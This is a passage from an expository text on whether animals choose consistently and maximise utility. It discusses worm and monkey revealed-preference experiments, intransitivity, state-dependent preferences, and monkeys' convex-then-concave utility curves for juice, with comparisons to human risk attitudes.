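The experimenters clamped each worm by its middle at the border between two streams of liquid, one carrying each food, and left its head free to swing between them. A worm swallows by contracting its throat, and electrodes recorded every contraction, or pump. Pumps served as money. Halving the density of bacteria in a stream doubled the pumps needed to swallow the same amount, and so doubled the price. The worms didn't need to know about a budget, because a pump spent in one stream couldn't be spent in the other. Some worms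 pumped much more than others, so Katzen and colleagues used the share of its pumps that each worm spent on each food.

Experimenters tested two groups of worms on seven budgets, each of which set a different limit on the combinations of two foods a worm could eat. Only one group had previously spent about a day among patches of both foods. Neither group made inconsistent choices. But worms that divided their feeding pumps between the foods at random would also have passed 87% of the time, because these seven budgets give few opportunities for contradictions. Random choosers would pass a standard eleven-budget test only 6% of the time. The experimenters did not run this test, but they predicted from the seven-budget results that the worms would have at least a 98% chance of passing it.

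They also proved that an animal cannot violate the axiom in this set-up if its share of pumps on a food never falls when that food becomes relatively cheaper. This explains the high predicted pass rate, but it also means that a worm could pass without responding to the food at all. A worm that swings its head evenly and pumps at a constant rate, whatever is in the streams, would spend half its budget on each food at any prices, exactly as if it were maximising the product of the two amounts. It would therefore pass with any number of budgets.

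The real worms used more of their pumps on *Comamonas* as it became relatively denser, and experience with both foods increased that share. When *Comamonas* was dilute enough, they used most of their pumps on the other food. These responses are better evidence that the worms trade off food quality against density than the absence of violations is.

Katzen and colleagues could not determine what the worms maximise. A worm that maximised the total amount of food, the amount of the better food, or a simple estimate of its own growth would have fed from only one stream, but most worms fed from both. They may benefit from a mixture, or they may be unable to keep their heads on one side. The researchers also recorded from AWC, a food-sensing neuron, whose responses grew with experience of the foods but did not track the utility or value of either one.

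### Consistent on average

Each worm faced only one combination of prices, for 12 minutes, so that it would not fill up. No individual worm could therefore contradict itself, and the consistency was between the averages of different worms, which can be consistent even when individual choices are not.

In *Making sense of monkey business*, Allen, Dziewulski and Rehbeck (2021) reanalysed a 2006 experiment by Keith Chen and colleagues in which three capuchin monkeys traded tokens for food. At first a token bought either one slice of apple or one treat (a gelatin cube or a grape). Later a token bought either two slices of apple or one treat. Each monkey made between 6 and 22 sets of choices at each price.

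Two of the three monkeys made individual choices that contradicted each other, but the average choices of all three were consistent. For example, one of the two averaged about 6 slices and 6 treats at the first prices, and 9 slices and 4.5 treats at the second. The second combination totals 13.5 items, and the monkey could afford only 12 at the first prices, so it had never turned that combination down.

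According to Allen and colleagues, most animal studies have tested averages, while studies of people usually test single choices, so a finding that animals are as rational as people may come from an easier test. They also considered a model in which a monkey has different moods, each with its own utility function, and its mood varies from one set of choices to the next. All three monkeys' choices fitted that model.

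### Two juices in one offer

A single monkey can make thousands of choices, so it can be tested in more detail. In *Monkeys choose as if maximizing utility compatible with basic principles of revealed preference theory*, a 2017 study by Pastor-Bernier, Plott and Schultz, two rhesus monkeys chose between bundles that each contained two liquids. The heights of two bars on a screen showed the amounts. The experimenters kept one bundle fixed. In the other bundle, they set the amount of one liquid and varied the amount of the other liquid until the monkey was indifferent between the bundles.

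If we repeat this for many bundles and plot the amount of each liquid on its own axis, the bundles that the animal finds equally good form an indifference curve. Its slope gives the exchange rate between the two liquids, which may change along the curve. If the animal likes both liquids, it prefers bundles on curves further from the origin.

Indifference curves cannot cross if the monkey has a utility function and prefers more juice to less. Suppose two curves cross at a bundle X. Take Y on one curve and Z on the other, where Z has more of both juices than Y. The monkey is indifferent between Y and X, and between X and Z, so it should be indifferent between Y and Z. But it should also prefer Z, which has more of both juices. In this experiment, none of the curves crossed for any pair of liquids.

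The shape of the curves depended on the liquids. The curves for blackcurrant with strawberry were nearly straight, so the monkey traded the two at an almost constant rate. When the experimenters added flavour enhancers to the juices, the curves bent towards the origin, which means the monkey preferred a mixture to either juice alone. The curves for blackcurrant with apple squash bent the other way. With lemon juice, yoghurt or salt water, the curves sloped upwards, because the monkey needed extra blackcurrant to make up for more of the other liquid. A test that assumes more is better would therefore give misleading results for these liquids.

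The experimenters also used the curves to predict indifference points that they had left out of the fit. The predictions were off by an average of 0.02 ml for new points on known curves and 0.04 ml for entirely new curves. They then tested transitivity using bundles from different curves. In three sets of tests, average violation rates ranged from 0 to 13% of trials, and were generally no higher than the rates at which the monkeys picked the worse of two bundles in a direct comparison. This suggests that the violations were occasional mistakes rather than part of a systematic cycle.

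Pastor-Bernier and colleagues also calculated an index modelled on Afriat's, which ranged from 0.83 to 1. They did not use prices or budgets, so these values are not directly comparable with the shopper's 0.875. The monkeys had months of practice, which may have made them more consistent than monkeys usually are.

People aren't clearly more consistent than monkeys. Pastor-Bernier, Volkmann and colleagues (2020), in *Experimentally Revealed Stochastic Preferences for Multicomponent Choice Options*, had 24 people choose between pairs of milkshakes in the same kind of test, and their trade-offs were about as precise as the monkeys'.

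### How drinking reshapes the curves

The monkeys' indifference curves changed as they drank. In their 2021 study of satiety, Pastor-Bernier and colleagues let a monkey choose between 0.6 ml of blackcurrant juice and a bundle of 0.3 ml of grape juice with some blackcurrant. At first the monkey was indifferent when the bundle contained 0.1 ml of blackcurrant, so the grape juice was worth 0.5 ml of blackcurrant. As the session went on, the bundle needed more blackcurrant to match the blackcurrant alone. If it had needed 0.3 ml, for example, the grape juice would have been worth only 0.3 ml of blackcurrant.

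On a graph with grape juice on the horizontal axis, this change flattened the curves. Curves that had bent towards the origin also became nearly straight and then bent outwards, because a monkey that had drunk a lot of grape juice would give up much blackcurrant only for a large amount of grape. The curves still sloped downwards, so grape juice still had positive value, though less than before. The experimenters found similar changes with water and with strawberry, mango and apple juice. Peach juice was the exception, as it lost less value than blackcurrant did.

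A single function of the amounts on offer can't describe a monkey's choices both early and late in such a session. If we pooled the early and late choices, they could easily contradict each other, even if the monkey was consistent at each moment.

### Cycles and irrelevant options

Some experiments have found preferences that no fixed ranking could produce. In 2001 the biologist Thomas Waite reported on gray jays that could take raisins from inside a tube, with larger numbers placed further in. The birds preferred one raisin to two, and two to three, but did not prefer one to three. A bird might choose the nearer raisins when the amounts are similar and the larger amount when the difference is big.

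Sharoni Shafir reported intransitive choices by honeybees in 1994. *Contextuality in Collective Intelligence* describes the experiment's artificial flowers as ranging from short ones with weak sugar solution to long ones with strong solution, so the bees had to weigh length against sugar concentration. The same article describes wasps that relied mainly on the amount of food at first and on its location later. Such a shift could make a wasp's choices intransitive even if its preferences were consistent at each moment.

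The roundworm *C. elegans* can also have cyclic preferences. Iwanir, Ruach and colleagues found doses of three attractive odours at which worms preferred trimethylthiazole to isoamyl alcohol, isoamyl alcohol to diacetyl, and diacetyl to trimethylthiazole (*Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects within single sensory neurons*, 2019).

A group can produce a cycle like this even if every member's preferences are transitive. Call the odours T, I and D. Suppose one worm ranks them T > I > D, another I > D > T, and a third D > T > I. Then two of the three prefer T to I, two prefer I to D, and two prefer D to T. Iwanir and colleagues ruled out this explanation. But they found the cycle by adjusting doses in sets of odours that had already looked intransitive, so their result shows that such cycles exist, but not that they are common.

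Some cycles are likely to appear by chance. If an animal chooses at random between A and B, B and C, and A and C, there are eight possible results, and two of them are cycles, so it will look transitive 75% of the time. Dechaume-Moncharmont and colleagues (2013), in *Female mate choice in convict cichlids is transitive*, compared their results with this baseline. Of 40 female fish choosing among males, 36 (90%) were transitive. That is significantly more than the 30 expected from random choice, but the difference is smaller than the 90% figure alone suggests.

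A single ranking also requires that irrelevant options don't affect preferences. In Stevens's (2010) example, adding watermelons to a choice between bananas and apples should not change which of those two an animal prefers. This condition, called independence of irrelevant alternatives, is different from the independence axiom for gambles. In 2002 Melissa Bateson, Susan Healy and Andrew Hurly reported that adding a third artificial flower changed hummingbirds' preferences between two others. Parrish and colleagues (2018) list similar effects in starlings, honeybees, gray jays, cats and two species of monkey.

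Some forms of this effect are more serious than others. Suppose an animal chooses bananas 60% of the time and apples 40%. When watermelon becomes available, it chooses bananas 30% of the time, apples 40% and watermelon 30%. Apples have overtaken bananas, but this could happen if the animal's ranking changes with its mood and it likes watermelon best in half of the moods in which it prefers bananas to apples. Moods cannot explain an increase in the share of apples from 40% to 50%, because if each mood has a fixed ranking, a new option can only take choices away from the old ones.

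Pastor-Bernier and colleagues found no evidence that adding a third option disrupted their two monkeys' preferences. Over 1,438 choices, a monkey that preferred bundle x to bundle y still chose x most often when a third bundle was added. But x was well above the indifference curve of the other two, and a small effect would be easier to see when the options are nearly equal. In a more sensitive test, the experimenters offered three bundles and varied one until the monkey chose it a third of the time. The 33 resulting points were within 0.04 ml, on average, of the indifference curves from choices between two bundles.

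### Differences in hunger

Cynthia Schuck-Paim, Lorena Pompilio and Alex Kacelnik argued in 2004 that many apparent failures of rationality in animals result from changes in the animal's state. People can be told what the options are, but animals have to learn about them by trying them repeatedly. If a poor third option is available during this training, the animal may eat less and be hungrier when it later chooses. Its hunger, rather than the presence of the third option, may then change which option it prefers.

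In an experiment with starlings, adding a poor option affected the birds' choices when it also led to a difference in how hungry they were, and the effect disappeared when the experimenters removed that difference. This shows that hunger can produce the effect and that earlier experiments needed to control for it, but not that hunger explains the results with hummingbirds or the other species.

Hunger can also affect how consistent an animal's choices are. *Hunger enhances consistent economic choices in non-human primates* compared monkeys' choices between foods when they were hungry, partly fed and full. A monkey called Ada had several cycles in her preferences when full. A full monkey has little to lose by taking the worse of two foods, so its choices may be weaker evidence of its preferences. But Ada faced each pair only twice in each condition, so a few careless choices could create a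 cycle.

Alasdair Houston, John McNamara and Mark Steer went further in 2007, with a model in which intransitive choices are the best ones for the animal. A forager's best choice depends on its energy reserves. It may need to accept danger to get more food when its reserves are low, but it can choose a safer option when they are high. Its reserves, in turn, depend on which options it has had. An animal that faces A and B for some time may therefore have different reserves from one that faces B and C, or A and C. Its average choices across the three comparisons can then form a cycle, even though it maximised its fitness, its expected success in surviving and reproducing, throughout.

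The animal in this model maximises its fitness, which depends on its reserves as well as the option it takes. A utility function defined only over the options leaves out those reserves. The model therefore gives reason to doubt that cyclic choices show an animal is badly designed, or that a well-designed animal must have a fixed ranking of foods.

### Can a change of state explain any choice?

If utility can depend on an animal's state, and we can assume that its state has changed whenever its choices conflict, then no choices could count against the hypothesis. For example, we could say that the original shopper's utility was 2o + a on Monday and o + 2a on Tuesday. Each function makes every way of spending that day's whole budget equally good, so any purchases would fit. The hypothesis is testable only if something other than the conflicting choices limits what the state can be.

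An experimenter can change an animal's state first and predict how its choices will change. In the 2017 experiment, Pastor-Bernier and colleagues gave the monkeys 100 to 175 ml of grape juice before some sessions. The satiety explanation predicts that grape juice should then lose value relative to blackcurrant, and it did. A gain in value would have shown that the explanation was wrong. The starling experiment tested a similarly risky prediction, that an effect would disappear when the birds' states were equal.

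Experimenters can also measure an animal's state without using its choices. In the 2021 experiment, the monkeys' licking in anticipation of grape juice declined as they drank, while their licking for blackcurrant hardly changed. This matched the fall in grape juice's value and gave separate evidence for it. By contrast, in Pastor-Bernier, Stasiak and Schultz (2019), *Orbitofrontal signals for two-component choice options comply with indifference curves*, the experimenters stopped recording from neurons when a monkey's choices between bundles had shifted beyond the error range of the first tests. This is a sensible way to keep recording conditions steady, but it would be circular to use the same rule to discard contradictory choices and then report that the rest were consistent.

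Assumptions about how the state varies can make the hypothesis testable without measuring the state. Suppose the shopper makes many purchases at both Monday's and Tuesday's prices, and each mood is as common at Monday's prices as at Tuesday's. No consistent mood can lead to both 3 oranges and 2 apples at Monday's prices and 2 oranges and 3 apples at Tuesday's, so the percentages of the time that the shopper makes these two purchases can't add up to more than 100. If each were 40%, moods could explain the contradictions, but if each were 60%, they could not. All three capuchins met this kind of condition, although it was not a very demanding test with only two sets of prices.

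Letting preferences depend on an animal's state makes the hypothesis less informative. If a monkey's ranking of juices were fixed, we could predict its choice from the offer alone, but if the ranking depends on thirst and recent drinking, we also need to know how thirsty the monkey is and what it has drunk. Allowing for state still seems reasonable, because animals need to value water more when they are thirsty in order to survive.

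The worms' preferences among odours are harder to fit to a single utility function. Iwanir and colleagues trace the cycle to asymmetric effects within single sensory neurons, which suggests that the value of an odour depends on which other odour is present. If we counted the other odour's presence as part of the worm's state, the utility of each option could differ in every comparison, and we could explain away any cycle.

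## Do monkeys seek risk when rewards are small and avoid it when they are large?

Choices between sure amounts of juice don't show the shape of a monkey's utility curve, so Stauffer and colleagues had two male rhesus monkeys choose between sure amounts and gambles. Both monkeys sought risk when the rewards were a few tenths of a millilitre and avoided it when the rewards were about a millilitre.

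On each trial, a monkey chose between two pictures by looking at one of them for half a second. A picture with one horizontal bar represented a sure amount of blackcurrant juice, and a higher bar meant more juice. A picture with two bars represented a gamble with a 50% chance of each bar's amount.

The experimenters measured certainty equivalents with the same procedure as Lak and colleagues, adjusting the sure amount after each choice. The table gives the averages for three gambles in which the larger reward was 0.3 ml more than the smaller one.

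| Gamble | Average payoff | Certainty equivalent, monkey A | Certainty equivalent, monkey B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 or 0.4 ml | 0.25 ml | 0.34 ml | 0.32 ml |
| 0.5 or 0.8 ml | 0.65 ml | 0.71 ml | 0.71 ml |
| 0.9 or 1.2 ml | 1.05 ml | 0.92 ml | 0.91 ml |

Monkey A valued the smallest gamble at 0.34 ml, most of the way from its worse outcome to its better one. It valued the largest, which paid 0.9 ml or 1.2 ml with equal probability, at only 0.92 ml. Misjudging the 50% chance would have made the monkey overvalue all three gambles or undervalue all three, so that alone can't explain the switch from seeking risk to avoiding it.

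A monkey could have exploited this procedure by taking the gamble just to get a better sure offer on the next trial. The experimenters therefore repeated the test with sure amounts that varied at random, regardless of the monkey's earlier choices. Both monkeys still sought risk with the small gamble and avoided it with the large one.

### Building the curve by bisection

The bisection method, also called the fractile method, measures utility by keeping the odds of a gamble at 50/50 and varying the amounts, whereas the earlier example with raisins and cereal varied the probabilities. Stauffer and colleagues set the utility of 0.1 ml at 0 and the utility of 1.2 ml at 1. A 50/50 gamble between these amounts has an expected utility of 0.5, so the sure amount that a monkey finds equally good also has a utility of 0.5.

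On one day, that amount was 0.76 ml. The experimenters then used 0.76 ml as an outcome in two new gambles. One paid 0.1 or 0.76 ml, with utilities of 0 and 0.5, so its certainty equivalent of 0.57 ml had a utility of 0.25. The other paid 0.76 or 1.2 ml, with utilities of 0.5 and 1, so its certainty equivalent of 0.85 ml had a utility of 0.75. Four more gambles filled in the ends of the curve. Stauffer and colleagues list all seven certainty equivalents from that day:

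| Step | Gamble | Average payoff | Certainty equivalent | Utility of that amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 or 1.2 ml | 0.65 ml | 0.76 ml | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.1 or 0.76 ml | 0.43 ml | 0.57 ml | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.76 or 1.2 ml | 0.98 ml | 0.85 ml | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.1 or 0.57 ml | 0.34 ml | 0.42 ml | 0.125 |
| 5 | 0.85 or 1.2 ml | 1.03 ml | 0.95 ml | 0.875 |
| 6 | 0.1 or 0.42 ml | 0.26 ml | 0.32 ml | 0.063 |
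| 7 | 0.95 or 1.2 ml | 1.08 ml | 1.01 ml | 0.938 |

The marginal utility between two neighbouring amounts is the gain in utility divided by the extra juice. Going from 0.1 to 0.32 ml adds 0.063 to utility, a rate of about 0.3 per millilitre. The rate is 1.3 between 0.57 and 0.76 ml and reaches 2.8 between 0.76 and 0.85 ml. It then falls to about 0.3 between 1.01 and 1.2 ml. The utility curve is therefore convex up to roughly 0.8 ml and concave above that.

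The method does not force this shape on the data, because each certainty equivalent could have fallen anywhere between the gamble's two outcomes. But an error in one measurement, such as the 0.76 ml, would carry over into every later step. The experimenters reduced this problem by measuring each gamble several times before using its certainty equivalent in the next one. They also built the whole curve 14 times with monkey A and 15 times with monkey B, and averaged the results. The only constraint they imposed on the fitted curves was that more juice could never reduce utility.

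### Testing the curve

Stauffer and colleagues first checked that the monkeys understood the bars. A sure 0.4 ml of juice is always at least as good as a gamble that yields either 0.1 or 0.4 ml, and sometimes better, so economists say it stochastically dominates the gamble. The gamble likewise dominates a sure 0.1 ml. With all four gambles tested this way, both monkeys preferred the dominant option. Any animal that understands the bars and likes more juice should do the same, so this result is not evidence about the shape of the curve.

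A harder test was to predict the monkeys' certainty equivalents for 12 gambles that the experimenters had not used to build the curve. One of these paid 0.5 or 0.9 ml. If we draw straight lines between the points in the table above, these amounts have utilities of about 0.19 and 0.81, so the expected utility is 0.5 and the predicted certainty equivalent is 0.76 ml. The measured values were 0.76 ml for monkey A and 0.79 ml for monkey B, both above the average payoff of 0.7 ml.

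The same rough calculation is less accurate for the gamble on 0.9 or 1.2 ml. It gives a value of 0.98 ml, which is correctly below the average payoff of 1.05 ml, but the monkeys actually valued the gamble at 0.92 and 0.91 ml. The experimenters based their predictions on each monkey's averaged curve instead of one day's points, and those predictions were good overall.

A monkey that cared only about average payoffs would also value richer gambles more, so the predictions would have partly matched the measurements anyway. To account for this, the experimenters subtracted the average payoff from both. The bend in the curve still predicted how far each gamble's value lay above or below its average payoff. Monkey B valued gambles at more than their average payoff whenever that average was 0.85 ml or less. Monkey A did the same up to 0.8 ml, except for one gamble with an average payoff of 0.4 ml,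 which it valued at 0.38 ml.

The monkeys' choices did not depend significantly on whether the previous outcome had been better or worse than expected, or on how much juice they had already received that day. Fullness therefore doesn't seem to explain their caution about large rewards.

The monkeys may instead have judged each amount relative to the range on offer, liking risk in the lower part of any range and disliking it in the upper part. If so, a range of 0 to 0.5 ml should produce a smaller copy of the whole curve, including a concave part. Stauffer and colleagues tested monkey B on this range and found only a convex curve, like the beginning of the original one. However, these gambles paid 0.5 ml or nothing, with chances from 5% to 95%, and the researchers acknowledge that distorted weighting of these probabilities may have contributed to the curve's shape.

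### Dopamine responses to equal surprises

Stauffer and colleagues then looked for the same curve in dopamine neurons, which respond when a reward is better or worse than expected. They recorded from 83 of these neurons while the monkeys saw pictures of the three gambles in the first table, one at a time, and received an outcome without making a choice. The better outcome of each gamble was always 0.15 ml more than the gamble's average. Neurons that tracked volume would respond equally to all three better outcomes, while neurons that tracked utility would respond most where the curve was steepest.

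On the one-day curve above, the extra 0.15 ml adds about 0.07 to utility in the smallest gamble, 0.26 in the middle one and 0.05 in the largest. The neurons' responses, measured as effect sizes relative to their normal firing, were 0.7, 1.4 and 0.6. The middle gamble produced the largest response, as the utility curve predicts, but the responses were not proportional to the gains in utility. Of the 83 neurons, 27 individually responded significantly more to the good outcome of the middle gamble than to those of the other two.

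The monkeys could tell they were getting the better outcome only when the juice kept flowing beyond the smaller amount, which happened later in the larger gambles. The experimenters simulated this delay with a standard learning model, but it could not produce the pattern. It is harder to exclude the possibility that the neurons are most sensitive near the usual reward. They would then respond in the same way, because the middle gamble's average, 0.65 ml, was also the average across the whole task. Monkey B's convex curve for the narrower range counts against a similar explanation of its choices, but the experimenters did not record from neurons during that test.

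When a gamble paid the smaller amount, the population's responses were not significantly related to the slope of the curve. Dopamine neurons normally fire slowly, so their firing can fall much less than it can rise, which might make a real difference hard to detect.

The experimenters also gave the monkeys 12 different amounts of juice at unpredictable times while recording from 37 other neurons. The average responses correlated with the utility curves at 0.94 and 0.97. Any response that rises with the amount of juice would correlate fairly well with a rising curve, so the three equal surprises are stronger evidence. The match is still notable because economists usually infer marginal utility from choices, and this signal varied in a similar way when the monkeys made no choices.

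Such a signal could help an animal learn its attitude to risk. Stauffer and colleagues trained a learning model on monkey A's neural responses to unpredicted juice, and the model learned to assign a higher value to a gamble yielding 0.1 or 1.2 ml than to one yielding 0.5 or 0.8 ml. Both gambles average 0.65 ml, and the monkeys also valued the riskier one more. The responses therefore contain enough information for the model to learn the preference, but this doesn't show that the preference originates in dopamine neurons.

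### Gambles with three outcomes

If the curve describes how a monkey values juice, it should also predict choices between more complicated gambles. Genest, Stauffer and Schultz (2016) tested this in *Utility functions predict variance and skewness risk preferences in monkeys*, using two monkeys that chose with a joystick. The researchers again used blackcurrant juice and built the curves by bisection from two-outcome gambles, this time between 0.1 and 1.3 ml. The curves were convex up to about 1 ml and concave above that.

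The experimenters then offered gambles with three equally likely outcomes. One pair differed only in spread:

- 0.2, 0.6 or 1.0 ml
- 0.5, 0.6 or 0.7 ml

Both gambles average 0.6 ml. Monkey A's curve gives the gamble with the wider spread an expected utility of 0.23 and the other 0.13, so the monkey should prefer the wider spread, and both monkeys did. When the experimenters raised the average payoff so that the gambles lay on the concave part of the curve, monkey B switched to preferring the narrower spread. They report this reversal only for monkey B, and its preference for the narrower spread was statistically much weaker than its earlier preference for the wider one.

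Two gambles can also have the same average and the same variance, a standard measure of spread, but differ in skewness, meaning how lopsided the outcomes are:

- 0.32, 0.42 or 1.06 ml
- 0.14, 0.78 or 0.88 ml

The first gamble usually delivers less than its average but sometimes much more, while the second usually delivers more than its average but sometimes very little. Their expected utilities on monkey A's curve are 0.26 and 0.20. Because the curve rises slowly at first, most of the first gamble's utility comes from the chance of 1.06 ml. Both monkeys preferred the first gamble, as predicted. Monkey B preferred a gamble of this type even when it delivered slightly less on average, 0.53 ml against 0.56 ml.

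Always choosing the picture with the highest bar would produce many of these results, but it does not explain all of monkey B's choices. In the test with larger rewards, monkey B preferred the gamble whose highest bar was lower. Genest and colleagues also found that once they knew a gamble's expected utility, its variance or skewness did not significantly improve their predictions of when a monkey would take it over a sure amount, so the monkeys did not seem to have a separate liking for spread or lopsidedness.

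However, their choices were noisy. When the only difference between two gambles was that one had a better middle outcome, both monkeys chose the better gamble in more than 60% of trials, but they still chose the worse one fairly often. The curve describes what these monkeys tended to prefer, but any single choice remains quite uncertain.

The experimenters considered whether the convex part of the curve was a side effect of using a joystick. If the smallest rewards were not worth the effort of moving it, the monkeys might have treated them as losses. In a separate test, monkey B completed 1,500 trials over two days, 84% of them correctly, for at most 0.1 ml per movement, so even this amount was apparently worth the effort.

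They also checked again whether the curve depended on the range of rewards. For monkey A, they built one curve from 0.1 to 1 ml and another from 1 to 1.3 ml. When joined, the two closely matched the curve for the full range. This test did not vary the probabilities, and it supports the result from the earlier experiment, although the upper curve was based on only six certainty equivalents.

### Similar curves for people and money

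In 1948, long before these experiments, Milton Friedman and Leonard Savage tried to explain why the same people buy insurance and lottery tickets. They suggested that utility is concave at low levels of wealth, convex at intermediate levels and concave again at high levels. Someone near the top of the lower concave part might insure a house against fire and also buy a ticket for a prize large enough to reach the upper concave part.

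Harry Markowitz objected in 1952 that this curve predicts strange behaviour. Georgalos, Paya and Peel (2018) explain in *On the Contribution of the Markowitz Model of Utility* that a person in the convex part would be willing to insure other people at an expected loss. A wealthy person would be willing to bet a large fraction of their wealth at unfair odds. Markowitz therefore measured gains and losses relative to a person's customary wealth. His curve is convex for small gains and concave for large ones, so both rich and poor people can enjoy small gambles and avoid large ones.

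For gains, Georgalos and colleagues write such a curve as

u(g) = 1 − e^(−αg^η),

where g is the gain, α is positive and η is greater than 1. The curve is convex while αηg^η is less than η − 1 and concave beyond that. In their example, η is 2 and α is 0.0006, so the change comes when 0.0012g² equals 1, at a gain of about 29. A larger α would make the person cautious at smaller gains.

The monkeys' curves resemble Markowitz's more than Friedman and Savage's, because they start out convex. But they match only the part of his proposal about gains. Markowitz also suggested that people avoid risk when losses are small and seek it when losses are large, and neither monkey experiment tested this, because neither took juice away.

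Markowitz based his idea on an informal survey. *Anomalies to Markowitz's Hypothesis and a Prospect-Theoretical Interpretation*, by Scholten and Read, reports that his respondents preferred a one in ten chance of $1 to a sure 10 cents, but preferred a sure $1 million to a one in ten chance of $10 million. Scholten and Read tested the idea on a larger scale. In the experiment most like the monkeys' task, 255 people chose between a sure gain and a 50% chance of twice as much, with the sure gain rising from $0.25 to $250,000. About 60% switched from seeking risk to avoiding it as the amounts grew.

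These payoffs were hypothetical, and people may be more careless with an imaginary quarter than with a real one. But an earlier experiment by Hogarth and Einhorn, which Scholten and Read review, used real payoffs of 10 cents and $10, and people also became more cautious about gains as the stakes rose. Results for losses were much less regular. In the experiment with 50/50 gambles, only 7% of people showed Markowitz's full pattern for gains and losses.

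Markowitz's curve doesn't describe everyone's choices over gains either. Georgalos and colleagues analysed three sets of human choices with models that allowed for different types of people. In the best-fitting models, between 23% and 48% of people made choices consistent with Markowitz's curve. The other people's choices were better explained by also including misweighting of probabilities.

The comparison with monkeys is also imperfect because the human gambles became riskier as the stakes rose. A person choosing between a sure $250,000 and a 50% chance of $500,000 could end up with nothing. The monkeys' small and large gambles both varied by only 0.15 ml on either side of their averages. The monkeys' caution about the large gamble is therefore more surprising than a person's caution about losing a sure $250,000.

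### What counts as a large reward

Even the monkeys' largest reward, about a millilitre, was well under 1% of the juice they received in a day. Stauffer and colleagues normally recorded 150 to 180 trials per neuron and two or three neurons per day. With an average reward of 0.65 ml, this comes to roughly 200 to 350 ml of juice a day.

A monkey that valued juice only by its daily total would have little reason to care about the risk in any of these gambles, just as Rabin's expected-utility maximisers should hardly mind a small bet. Winning or losing 0.15 ml relative to the average would barely change the total, so the monkey's utility curve would be almost straight over that range, and many wins and losses would cancel out over the day. The monkey would also have no reason to treat a gamble averaging 0.25 ml differently from one averaging 1.05 ml. The measured curves therefore seem to describe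 how a monkey values each delivery of juice by itself.

Markowitz's respondents may have had quite different reasons for their choices than the monkeys. A sure $1 million would change most people's lives, while missing a sip has no comparable effect on a monkey that will get another offer within seconds. As a hypothesis for further work, Genest and colleagues suggest that the monkeys' curve may come from general properties of neurons. A weak stimulus may hardly trigger a response, so doubling it can more than double the response, while a neuron that is already firing strongly cannot fire much more.

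The exact reward size at which monkeys start avoiding risk is also uncertain. It was between 0.8 and 0.9 ml in the first experiment and about 1 ml in the second, and each used only two monkeys and one kind of juice. The monkeys in the first experiment had unusually long practice, with more than 10,000 trials for each of the main gambles. Monkeys in some other experiments have shown different attitudes to risk, so we can't assume that an untrained monkey, or one choosing between pieces of fruit, would switch at a similar size, or at all.

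## Is an animal's attitude to risk the same across tasks, states and goods?

A utility curve measured in one experiment is most useful if it predicts the same animal's choices in the next, but the curve might change with the task, the rewards the animal is used to, or how thirsty it is. *On the flexibility of basic risk attitudes in monkeys* (Farashahi, Azab and colleagues, 2018) compared the choices of three male rhesus monkeys in two gambling games, one for juice and one for tokens. Two of the monkeys played both.

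### Juice and tokens

In the juice game, a monkey chose between two bars on a screen. A grey bar gave 0.125 ml of juice for certain. Other bars were gambles that gave about 0.165 or 0.24 ml for a win and nothing for a loss, and the size of the coloured part showed the chance of winning. In the token game, a gamble could add up to three tokens or take away up to two, and six tokens earned 0.3 ml of juice. The monkeys completed 108,272 trials with juice and 66,500 with tokens.

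The monkeys sought risk in both games. When two options had the same average payoff, they usually took the one with the smaller chance of a larger prize. They also preferred a bet with equal chances of winning or losing the same number of tokens to a certainty of no change. People tend to refuse such bets, but the rules may have encouraged the monkeys to take them, because a monkey with no tokens had none to lose.

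Farashahi and colleagues fitted utility curves of the form x^α, which are convex when α is above 1. The median α was 2.95 for juice and 1.58 for tokens in fits that allowed the monkeys to misjudge probabilities, and 2.57 and 1.49 in fits that took probabilities at face value. On the face-value curves, a 50% chance of a prize is worth as much as a sure 76% of it in the juice game and a sure 63% in the token game, compared with 50% for a risk-neutral monkey. The difference between the games also appeared within each monkey that played both.

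Attention may explain part of the difference. In the juice game, the researchers predicted choices better when they assumed that a monkey gave about twice as much weight to the gamble with the larger prize. This assumption lowered the exponent for juice to 1.74. A similar assumption in the token game lowered the exponent to 1.43, though it hardly improved the predictions. Much of the apparent difference in how steeply utility rises could therefore be a difference in which prizes the monkeys noticed.

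None of this contradicts the curve Stauffer and colleagues found, convex for small rewards and concave for large ones. All the rewards in the juice game were small enough that Stauffer's monkeys would have sought risk too. Farashahi and colleagues could not have found a switch to caution even with larger rewards, because x^α is either convex everywhere or concave everywhere.

The results of *Cognitive influences on risk-seeking by rhesus macaques* (Hayden, Heilbronner and colleagues, 2008) are harder to reconcile with any utility curve. Monkeys chose between a gamble on a large or a small reward and an option that alternated between the same two rewards. In the long run, both options deliver large and small rewards equally often, so their average utility is the same whatever the shape of the curve. Yet the monkeys preferred the gamble. Uncertainty about the outcome seems to have attracted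 them, and a utility function that depends only on reward size can't explain that.

Heilbronner and Hayden (2013), in *Contextual Factors Explain Risk-Seeking Preferences in Rhesus Monkeys*, suggest that the usual laboratory task encourages monkeys to gamble because the stakes are tiny, the next gamble comes within seconds, and the monkeys learn the odds by experience. People also take more risks when little is at stake, which *Economic risk coding by single neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex* calls the "playing for peanuts" effect.

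Small stakes can't fully explain monkeys' attitudes to risk. In *Risky business*, Xu and Kralik (2014) used larger rewards, gave food instead of fluid, ran fewer trials per session and included gambles that could yield nothing, but their monkeys still preferred risk. The monkeys switched to the safe option only when its average reward was larger. By contrast, Eisenreich, Hayden and Zimmermann (2019), in *Macaques are risk-averse in a freely moving foraging task*, found that monkeys were cautious when they moved around to collect their food. Two monkeys in *An asymmetry of treatment between lotteries involving gains and losses in rhesus monkeys* (2019) were neutral or slightly cautious about gains even in a laboratory gambling task.

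Some of the variation in attitudes to risk seems to come from the animals rather than the tasks. De Petrillo and Rosati (2021), in *Variation in primate decision-making under uncertainty and the roots of human economic behaviour*, review experiments in which chimpanzees took more risks than bonobos on matched tasks. They connect this to diet, because chimpanzees rely more on seasonal fruit and risky hunting, while bonobos can fall back on plants that are always available. Species can therefore differ reliably in their attitudes to risk on one task even if each animal's attitude changes from task to task.

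### Weeks of small or large rewards

The monkeys' utility curves may also depend on which rewards the monkeys are used to. Two earlier checks suggested that they don't, because curves measured over narrower reward ranges looked like pieces of the full curve. Bujold, Ferrari-Toniolo and Schultz (2021), in *Adaptation of utility functions to reward distribution in rhesus monkeys*, tested this over a much longer time. They kept the rewards within one range for weeks, measured the curve on many days, and then changed the range. They used only 50/50 gambles, so the monkeys' distortion of probabilities was less of a concern than in Stauffer's narrower-range test.

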